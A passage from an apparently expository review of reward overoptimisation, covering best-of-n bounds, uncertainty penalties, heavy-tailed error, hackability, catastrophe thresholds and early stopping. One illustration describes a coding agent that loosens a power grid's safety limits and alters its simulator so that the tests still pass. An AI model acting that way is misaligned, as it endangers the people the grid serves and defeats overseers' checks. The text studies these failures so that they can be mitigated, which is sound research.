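up to constant factors. The part with C shrinks as n grows, because more samples make it likelier that a good output is among them. The part with ε grows, because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as probable as before. If the outputs with the largest errors are the ones that become more probable, the mean squared error among chosen outputs can rise from ε² to nε², and the typical error from ε to ε√n.

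With ε = 0.01, the error term is 0.1 at n = 100 and 1 at n = 10,000. An error of 1 spans the whole range of rewards, so the guarantee is empty there. Huang and colleagues proved that losses of this order can occur. The bad case for n = 100 is a reward model that is right about 99% of outputs and overrates the other 1% by 0.1. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but best-of-100 will usually draw at least one overrated output. The bad case for n = 10,000 is a different reward model, with a much larger error on far fewer outputs. The ε√n term therefore describes the worst case at each n, and the loss from a particular reward model need not grow at that rate.

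Even with the best n, best-of-n can only guarantee a shortfall of at most about (Cε²)^(1/3), whereas the best guarantee any method can give is about √(Cε²). With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, these are 0.12 and 0.04, ignoring constants and logarithms. Best-of-n does worse because n must be large enough to find good outputs but small enough to avoid the reward model's errors.

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. It multiplies each output's starting probability by

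max(0, (r̂(y) − t) / β),

where r̂(y) is the proxy reward, β sets the degree of caution and the threshold t makes the probabilities add up to one. In practice it draws outputs one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to this weight. With β = 0.1, no output can become more than about ten times as probable as before, however many samples the method draws. Extra computation therefore cannot push performance below the guaranteed level.

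They compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 answers per problem from the language model Phi-3-Mini. The figures are changes in accuracy relative to a single answer:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
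| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The cautious method clearly helped with the weakest reward model. With the two largest, plain best-of-n did as well or slightly better, even at 8,192 samples. Huang and colleagues think this is because answers in these tests were either right or wrong. The ideal policy then raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and their theory predicts that best-of-n is close to optimal in that case if n is well chosen. They expect a larger difference between the methods when quality is graded more finely, for instance when a grader checks the whole proof rather than just the final answer.

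The verdict on best-of-n also depends on how success is measured. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) used the win rate, how often a judge prefers the chosen output to another one. They argue that this is closer than average true reward to how developers train and test reward models. They proved that earlier alternatives to best-of-n are suboptimal by this measure. Ordinary best-of-n can still overshoot, so they proposed a variant that provably does not.

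### Penalising unfamiliar answers

InferenceTimePessimism limits how much more probable any output can become, whether or not the reward model is likely to score it wrongly. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider this too conservative because it also limits outputs that are better than usual. Their method, caution, instead lowers the score of each output that looks unfamiliar to the reward model.

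To measure unfamiliarity, the method trains a second network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activations, the numbers the reward model computes on the way to a score. The prediction error is small for answers like those in training and tends to be large for unusual ones. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's proxy reward and keeps the answer with the highest result. This reverses a reinforcement learning technique that gives an agent a bonus for high prediction error so that it explores new situations.

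They tested it on answers from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, with OASST as the reward model and n up to 512. The predictor learned only from answers to GSM8K training problems. The other two benchmarks, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, contain harder mathematics and varied reasoning puzzles. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
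|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution greatly reduced overshoot on GSM8K but did not quite eliminate it. On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty worked best without the reward model's score, so choosing the most familiar-looking answer beat choosing the one the reward model rated highest. This is at least as much evidence that OASST is a poor reward model as it is evidence that caution works. OASST was also the weakest of the four reward models in Huang and colleagues' tests.

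Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. Yu and colleagues describe a wrong, wordy answer that ignored the required format. The reward model ranked it first of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A correct, short answer in the right format rose from 976th to first.

A more accurate predictor can give worse results. A full-size version predicted the activations with less error than a lightweight one (0.13 compared with 0.24), but it led to lower accuracy at n = 512 (80.2% compared with 82.2%). Yu and colleagues attribute this to the stronger predictor also handling unusual answers well, which makes them harder to detect. Predicting the outputs of a random network, a standard method in reinforcement learning, gave an accuracy of at most 74.9%.

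### How much preference data can buy

The methods so far take the reward model as given. Its quality depends partly on how many comparisons it learned from, and Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for that. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats from its start, the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

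√min(log M, K).

The model treats the true rewards of all possible outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of the outputs are suitable answers to any given question. The starting policy does not depend on the rewards, so its gain is zero. The proof gives two separate limits on the gain.

The limit from K uses a standard inequality: when a policy moves K nats, the new average of any quantity g is at most K plus the logarithm of the old average of e^g. Let X be the chosen output's true reward minus the overall average, and take g = tX for some positive t. Under the starting policy X is normal, so the average of e^(tX) is e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes

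gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains why true reward at first grows with the square root of KL divergence, as in Gao and colleagues' curves.

M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs. The comparisons carry no information about other outputs, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. At most about 2pM of the compared outputs suit the question at hand. Even with all their true rewards available, a policy could only pick the best one, and the highest of that many normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. The gain cannot exceed the smaller of the two limits.

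A gain of this order is also achievable. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) outputs takes no more than M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. If the labels are noisy, ranking the outputs by how often they win works nearly as well once there are enough outputs.

The law implies that K should grow in step with log M. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many samples. The gain is small, since √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

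Aouad and colleagues used their gold model and proxies to test the part of the law that concerns M. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding questions, each with 300 comparisons. For each proxy, they took 128 questions it had not seen and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on them at any n up to 8,192. They then fitted these peaks with a constant plus a multiple of some function of M.

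For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, √M explained 80.3% and M explained 57.1%. Reweighting the same answers to simulate idealised training with a KL penalty gave almost identical figures.

This experiment confirms slow growth but not the square root, because √log M and log M fit almost equally well. Over the tested range, √log M plotted against log M is almost a straight line, departing from one by at most about 4% of its total rise. A statistical test could not distinguish the two for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better, at 95.4% compared with 95.1%. For the larger proxies with exact labels, the predicted √log M fitted better. With 4 billion parameters and simulated training, for example, it explained 97.0%, compared with 96.3% for log M, a statistically significant difference.

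More data of the same kind would only slowly show whether log M or √log M fits better. If both fits continued to 300 million comparisons, a thousand times the largest dataset, the total gain since M = 600 would be only about 14% larger under log M than under √log M. For now, the case for the square root rests mainly on the proof. The proof assumes normally distributed rewards, but the gold scores that Aouad and colleagues plotted for four test questions were all skewed towards low values.

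The law also describes only how high true reward can climb, not how it falls afterwards. In the proof, the proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons. Average proxy reward and average true reward are always equal for such a proxy, so true reward can level off as K grows but can't peak and then fall. A network trained on the same comparisons has no such guarantee, because it also scores outputs about which the comparisons contain no information.

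## How far can true reward fall? Two mathematical models

Two mathematical models differ on how far optimisation can lower true reward. In one, the proxy omits something people value, and true reward can end far below its starting level. In the other, the proxy equals true reward plus independent error, and selection can at worst return true reward to its starting level.

### Omitted goods that share a budget

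*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes each state of the world by how much it contains of various goods, such as happiness and beauty. True reward rises with every good. More of any good also uses more of a fixed budget, and only states within that budget are feasible. Each good has a lower bound. The proxy reward rises with every good it includes, but it omits at least one. The optimiser may take any route through the feasible states as long as proxy reward approaches its highest feasible value.

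They proved that if the optimiser settles on a state, every good the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. Suppose the proxy measures only happiness, and the optimiser has settled on a state with beauty above its lower bound. Removing a little beauty doesn't change the proxy, but it frees some of the budget. Spending that on happiness raises the proxy, so the original state did not maximise it.

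Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper, gives an example with these two goods. True reward is happiness plus beauty, neither can fall below zero, and the budget requires

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20.

The table shows one route from a start of 3 for each good, with happiness as the proxy:

| Happiness (proxy) | Beauty | Budget used | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
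| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

The optimiser first uses the unused part of the budget, which brings true reward close to its maximum of 6.64. After that, it can add happiness only by removing beauty, and each unit of beauty removed adds less happiness than the one before. Removing the last unit adds only 0.08 units of happiness.

True reward stops falling only when beauty reaches its lower bound. If that bound were −10, the optimiser would take beauty there to gain another 0.07 units of happiness, and true reward would end at −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this. It gives the condition under which every incomplete proxy can push true reward below any given level, provided that the lower bound of an omitted good is low enough. For any level of true reward, the states that reach it within the resource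 limit must form a compact (closed and bounded) set, ignoring the lower bounds. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or has low true reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True reward is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. When the proxy includes only two of the four, whichever two they are, true reward rises and then falls. The fall is limited because negative values also have positive squares, which count towards the limit of 100. An optimiser that weights its two quantities equally therefore leaves the other two at zero, and true reward ends at 14.1 out of a possible 20.

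### When the omission does harm

Neth has two objections to compactness. First, the theorem only covers cases where the lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. If the example starts with 2 units of each good, true reward begins at 4 and ends higher, at 4.25. Second, compactness rules out any true reward with a floor. If true reward were an S-shaped function of happiness plus beauty, always between 0 and 1, compactness would fail, but the optimiser would still remove all the beauty and leave people worse off than when they started with 3 units of each.

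Both objections are valid. The example starting at 2 and 2 also shows that optimisation can overshoot even when true reward ends above its starting level. If the optimiser spends the unused budget first, true reward rises from 4 to 6, then falls to 4.25.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires every best feasible state to contain more than the minimum of some omitted good. The proxy's maximum is then never the best state, though it may still improve on the start. Actual Balance requires some omitted good to be above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state with that good at its minimum to be worse than the start. Full optimisation then always does harm. Actual Balance correctly holds for the start of 3 and 3, where full optimisation does harm, and fails for the start of 2 and 2, where it does not.

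Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. Suppose there are three goods with a budget of 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 24, and the optimiser starts with 2 units of each, for a true reward of 6. If the proxy measures only x, the optimiser ends with 4.46 units of x and nothing else, which is worse than the start. But Actual Balance fails, because a state without y can reach a true reward of 7.05 by splitting the budget between x and z, as can a state without z by splitting it between x and y. The condition would cover this case if it were restricted to states in which all the omitted goods are at their minimum.

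Actual Balance also comes close to assuming its conclusion. Its argument rests mostly on the theorem that omitted goods end at their minimum, which depends on every good using up budget. In reality, some goods help to produce others. A factory manager who maximises output will still let workers rest if tired workers produce less, though only as much as output requires. The theorem also describes only the end of the process, so it gives no estimate of how soon the harm begins.

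Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the optimiser to keep every omitted good at its starting level, so that a suitable proxy rises only when true reward does. The second is for people to keep changing the proxy so that it always includes the goods for which a unit of budget currently matters most and least. Neth objects that this requires measuring every good and its effect on true reward, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He prefers to stop when things get worse and then look for a better proxy, but this still requires noticing the decline.

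### Independent error with a normal distribution

Now suppose the proxy omits nothing but is noisy. Let U = V + Z, where U is the proxy reward, V is the true reward and Z is an error independent of V. If V and Z are normally distributed with mean zero, true reward makes up the fixed share of the proxy score given earlier under Goodhart's law.

To derive this share, choose c so that V − cU is uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V and U is Var(V), because Z is independent of V, so we need Var(V) − c·Var(U) = 0, or

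c = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z)).

Uncorrelated normal variables are independent, so knowing U gives no information about V − cU. Since V − cU is zero on average, it is still zero on average when U = u, and outputs with proxy score u have an average true reward of cu.

If Var(V) = 1 and Var(Z) = 4, the share is one fifth. The highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs then has an average proxy score of about 7.2 and an average true reward of about 1.4. For a million outputs, these averages are about 10.9 and 2.2. Four fifths of the gain in proxy score is error, but average true reward never falls as the number of outputs grows.

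### Light and heavy tails

The result changes if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) modelled an optimiser that accepts only outputs with a proxy score above some threshold. If the error has a light enough tail and true reward has no upper limit, average true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and true reward has a sufficiently lighter one, average true reward returns to its starting level as the threshold rises.

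The table compares two kinds of error with the same mean (1.5) and variance (0.75). One is normally distributed, and the other is always at least 1 and exceeds z with probability 1/z³. True reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Lowest accepted proxy score | Average true reward, normal error | Average true reward, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
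| 10 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 10.6 | 0.15 |

When the error is normal, an extreme value of either the true reward V or the error Z is so rare that a high total most likely comes from fairly high values of both. When the error is heavy-tailed, a high total most likely comes from one huge error and an ordinary true reward. High scores are also much more common with heavy-tailed error, where about one output in 900 scores above 10, compared with one in 15 billion with normal error.

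Kwa and colleagues call the return to the starting level "catastrophic Goodhart", but true reward can't fall below that level in this model. An output with true reward v passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v, so better outputs are always at least as likely to pass as worse ones. The same argument applies to best-of-n and any other method that favours outputs only for their proxy scores.

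### Why a KL penalty does not prevent this

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty may fail to prevent this. If the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Their construction takes the outputs that score above a high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is about

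(c/t) × log( (c/t) / P(U > t) ).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. Suppose P(U > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. At t = 1,000, the policy gives 1% of its probability to outputs with U > t, which used to appear once in a billion draws, and the divergence is about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it gives only 0.001% to outputs with U > t, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. The average proxy reward rises by at least about 10 in both cases. True reward barely changes, because the policy behaves as before almost all the time. If P(U > t) were e^(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

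The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both proxy reward and divergence, and true reward might then rise too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a set value, because the policy can then gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers. A bounded reward would rule out the problem but can introduce another error. For example, a trading program whose reward counts profits and losses only up to a cap has no reason to avoid losses beyond the cap, even ruinous ones.

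### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens could have come from either kind of distribution. The Llama texts are the more relevant test, since no developer would start from a policy that writes random tokens.

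Random samples contain few extreme values, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed to find adversarial inputs. The best one scored only about 2.2, and its probability under Llama was around e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats but would raise average reward by less than 0.03. Selecting high-scoring texts would raise it far more for the same divergence.

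So these two reward models showed no sign of catastrophic Goodhart. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and it measured the tail of the whole reward, not of the error alone. Kwa and colleagues expect a light-tailed reward to have light-tailed error, though exceptions are possible.

### The independence assumption

Error is rarely independent of true reward. In extremal Goodhart, the outputs that the proxy overrates may be much worse than ordinary ones, as with Arbital's microscopic smiling faces. Independent error also cannot explain why, with Huang and colleagues' weakest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers did worse than taking a single answer.

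Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice, but reply that their result about KL divergence doesn't need it. The reassuring results for light-tailed error do need it, and weakening the assumption in the obvious ways makes them false. In their counterexample, true reward is standard normal. The error has a variance of 4 when true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so the proxy is exactly right about the best outputs. An output can score above 10 either because its true reward is above 10, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³, or because its true reward is between −1 and 1 and its error is large, which has a probability of about one in two million. The average true reward of outputs above the threshold therefore approaches 1 as the threshold rises (the paper gives 0, but the selection favours the top of the range from −1 to 1). If the error had a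 variance of 4 everywhere, this average would grow without limit, so removing the error from the best outputs makes selection worse.

Dependence is also their main explanation for the overshoot Gao and colleagues saw. If error is light-tailed and independent, true reward should keep rising, so they suspect optimising for error also activates features that people dislike. They can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed error, or that a better search would find heavy tails in public ones.

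### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

Neither model shows which proxies can never lower true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and increasing proxy reward can never reduce true reward.

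The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth 2.

If the robot can act at random, even the proxy that covers two rooms ranks a worse policy above a better one. Always cleaning the kitchen gives a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0, while cleaning the attic half the time gives 0.5 for both.

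Skalse and colleagues proved that this is almost always so. If every random policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward defines a direction of improvement in the space of these frequencies. If the two directions differ, some small change in the frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other, and random policies make every small change possible.

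With a finite set of policies, such a step may not be available, so other unhackable proxies can exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem on this point by excluding sets of policies whose frequencies all lie on one line. When the frequencies do lie on one line, every reward ranks the policies in one of two opposite orders or treats them all as equal, so no unhackable proxy can differ from the true reward in any interesting way.

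Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only harmful change is tiny or no optimiser would make it. Almost every proxy fails this test, so failing it doesn't indicate how much true reward is at risk.

### Large outcome spaces and catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the loss in true reward can be very large when a capable agent chooses among a vast number of outcomes. They compare two agents that know nothing about what people want. One acts at random, achieving little and doing little harm, while the other is highly skilled but pursues an arbitrary goal and may rearrange the world to suit it. They define catastrophe as a true reward below some threshold between what these two agents would earn.

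They illustrate this with a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could not have done this, because nobody would have accepted its code.

The main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain about true reward to avoid catastrophe:

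information ≥ (1/p) × KL( threshold ‖ ε ).

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent can bring about any one outcome. The second factor is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events, one with probability equal to the threshold and the other with a small probability ε. Roughly, ε is the true reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. The factor 1/p appears because a list of good outcomes must be long enough to include one that the agent can achieve.

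With a threshold of 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is less than many preference datasets contain. The theorem depends on how much information it takes to find any acceptable outcome, not to describe one in full. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a real coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes, because describing one outcome could take terabytes. But finding an acceptable outcome would take that much information only if acceptable outcomes were almost inconceivably rare.

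The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. It gives the same bound if all the outcomes in a group are achievable in the same circumstances, which is another strong assumption. The argument therefore gives conditions for catastrophe but doesn't show that real proxies meet them.

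Even under these conditions, weaker optimisation can help. They proved that, for any limit on information, some proxy and some level of optimisation do better than random action, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It doesn't show how to find that level or how large the gain is.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, measures catastrophe on a scale between two values. One is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and the other is the value of a very simple sequence of states chosen without regard to what people want. Performance halfway between them has a degree of catastrophe of 0.5. In a small grid world where people had already moved conditions towards a desirable place, the value without an agent was about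 7.8 and the value of the unrelated sequence was 0, so a result of about 3.9 would be halfway to catastrophe.

They illustrate the lower end with the building game Minecraft. If every block were chosen at random, the player's city would be gone, but nothing the player especially hates would have replaced it. At worst, then, an indifferent optimiser destroys what people have built, which is still better than the worst world imaginable. Similarly, the optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model removes omitted goods only because they use up budget.

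### Proxies that correlate with true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a weaker requirement than unhackability. It calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with true reward is r > 0 over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves true reward lower than under the base policy.

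Their remedy penalises χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which they calculate from how often each policy meets each combination of situation and action. If w is the new frequency divided by the old one, then

χ² = the average, under the base policy, of (w − 1)².

To see why this works, scale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals

r × (true reward) + √(1 − r²) × (remainder),

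where the remainder is uncorrelated with true reward and has the same mean and standard deviation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ². If the proxy rises by g, true reward must therefore rise by at least

(g − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

With r = 0.8, g = 0.9 and χ² = 1, true reward rises by at least 0.38 standard deviations. If χ² is 4 instead, the same proxy gain doesn't guarantee any rise in true reward, because the whole gain could have come from the remainder.

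The χ² penalty also works against the exploit that gets past a KL penalty. In the heavy-tailed example, moving the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises χ² from about 100,000 to 100 million. However, the guarantee requires the proxy reward to have finite variance, which the most extreme heavy-tailed distributions lack.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control, and in RLHF. Optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered true reward below that of the base policy. Penalising changes in how often situations and actions occur prevented this in every setting and improved on the base policy. The usual penalty, which applies only to changes in the choice of action, was hard to tune in some settings because a small change in actions can lead to very different situations.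 Results also depended less on the penalty's strength when it used χ² divergence rather than KL divergence.

The drawback is that the policy has to stay close to the base policy. If χ² is at most 1 and the base policy uses a strategy once in a million times, the policy can use that strategy at most about once in a thousand times, however good it is.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. They found an exact formula for that worst case. In the scaled units, true reward rises by at least

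r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

In the example with χ² = 1, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.38 to 0.46. A second version assumes that true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, and searches for the worst weights.

Liu and colleagues tested their methods in the same four settings and in a small tomato-watering game. Both versions did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' method on worst-case reward, as expected, since they optimise it. More usefully, they remained competitive on the true reward. Liu and colleagues also sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic settings. The general version had higher average rewards and less variation at most correlations. The version with known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features absent from training.

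Part of the improvement came from estimating more accurately how the frequencies had changed. Both methods use a neural network for this, and Laidlaw and colleagues had trained theirs too little. With more training, their method visited far fewer situations that the base policy never reaches.

Those situations remain a weak point because correlation under the base policy doesn't limit how bad they can be. Liu and colleagues therefore left the affected runs out of their worst-case scores and separately reported how often such situations occurred. Someone also has to choose r, because no one can measure it without knowing true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues chose it by looking at true reward, while Liu and colleagues chose it by worst-case reward, and their values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose.

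## Small decision problems: why steady ascent turns the wrong way at a boundary

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser raised true reward until it had used its whole budget, then lowered it. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar reversal in decision problems small enough for a computer to calculate any policy's true reward exactly. The limit in these problems is that a policy cannot choose an action more than 100% of the time.

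### Policies as points in a solid

The problems are Markov decision processes. At each step, an agent is in one of a finite number of states and chooses an action, which brings a reward and sets the probabilities of the next state. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

A policy's occupancy measure records how often it takes each action in each state, with the same discount:

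η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(state s and action a at step t).

The policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies,

J = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.

With the frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point, and the points together fill a convex solid with flat faces. Each corner is a policy that never acts at random. With |S| states and |A| actions, the solid has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. For any reward function, expected return changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the solid, and one direction gives the steepest increase. The angle θ between the steepest directions for the proxy and the true reward measures how much the two rewards differ. At 0° they rank all policies identically, as an unhackable proxy must when random policies are allowed.

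### Where the path bends

The simplest interesting solid is a square. Suppose a robot starts half its trips at door 1 and half at door 2, turns left or right, and is done. Let x be the share of trips from door 1 on which it turns left, and y the same share for door 2. For a pair of trips, one from each door, the proxy reward is 3x + y and the true reward is 2x − y, so the proxy rewards left turns at door 2 although they do harm. The slopes point along (3, 1) and (2, −1), and the angle between them is 45°, since

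cos θ = (3 × 2 − 1 × 1) / (√10 × √5) = 0.71.

The robot begins by turning at random. Steepest ascent on the proxy raises x three times as fast as y until x reaches 1. The robot then turns left on every trip from door 1, so only y can still increase. The path bends and follows the edge of the square to the corner.

| Point on the path | x | y | Proxy, 3x + y | True reward, 2x − y | Another true reward, x + 2y |
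|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Bend | 1 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Before the bend, the path runs straight up the proxy's slope, so true reward must rise if θ is below 90°. After the bend, the path no longer points along that slope, so true reward can fall even if θ is below 90°. Here it falls by 0.33 while the proxy gains another 0.33.

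The last column shows a different true reward that is also 45° from the proxy but rises all the way, so the angle alone doesn't determine what happens at a boundary. The outward direction of the edge x = 1 is (1, 0), which is 18° from the proxy's slope. Moving along this edge lowers true reward only if the true reward's slope lies on the opposite side of that outward direction from the proxy's slope. An angle θ above 18° is necessary for this but not sufficient.

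In larger problems the path may meet many faces, and it can turn against the true reward at each one. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. If a later leg were steeper than an earlier one, a straight shortcut between them would be steeper than the earlier leg. A convex solid contains every straight line between its points, so the shortcut would have been available and steepest ascent would have taken it. The path therefore points further and further from the proxy's slope, which makes a fall in true reward more likely late in optimisation than early.

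### How often true reward fell

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in four kinds of environment. Gridworlds were square grids of up to 14 by 14 cells with two exits. Cliff worlds were grids where an agent beside the bottom row could slip off the edge. Random environments had 2 to 512 states and arbitrary transition probabilities. In tree environments, each action led to a branch, and half of the final branches led back to the root.

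For each environment, the researchers drew two reward functions at random and set a random share of the values in each to zero. One served as the true reward, and the proxies were ten mixtures of the two, ranging from close to the true reward to close to the other one. Almost all pairs of reward functions are nearly at right angles, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), so the proxies cover a wide range of angles to the true reward.

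They varied the strength of optimisation in two ways. In the first, they gave the agent a bonus of α times the entropy of its action choices, a measure of their randomness, and computed the best policy for the combined reward. In the second, they gave each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the highest total proxy reward obtainable after that action. In both, a large α gives nearly random behaviour, and an α close to zero gives the proxy's best policy. They defined strength as e^(−α) and used 27 levels from 0.01 to 0.99.

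These policies were computed separately and are not stages of a training run, but there is some reason to treat them as similar to such stages. For problems with linear rewards, one kind of gradient training passes through the same points as the best solution does when an entropy bonus weakens, according to *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (2024). The match is only approximate here because a bonus on action choices corresponds to a different entropy term, the conditional entropy, as *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains.

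To measure the loss, Karwowski and colleagues scaled true reward so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1. They then subtracted true reward at full strength from its highest value at any strength. In the robot example, true reward ranges from −1 to 2, so the fall of 0.33 is a loss of 0.11.

True reward fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. Each experiment combined one environment, one true reward, one proxy and one of the two methods, and any fall counted, however small. In the other 80.7%, true reward was highest at full strength. The 19.3% figure depends on the mixture of environments and angles, so it doesn't estimate how often real training runs overshoot.

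Most of the falls were small. In a follow-up on random environments, the fitted average loss rose from 0.3% of the full range for agents that ignored the future to 1.0% for agents that valued it as much as the present. Proxies further from the true reward caused larger falls and earlier turning points. But distance explained only about 8% of the variation in the size of the fall. This fits the robot example, where two true rewards at the same angle had opposite results. The number of states made no detectable difference.

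### A rule for stopping in time

Someone who sees only the proxy cannot tell which of the two true rewards in the table is the real one. Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule therefore guards against every true reward within a given angle θ of the proxy. It stops before the first step for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (steepness of the proxy).

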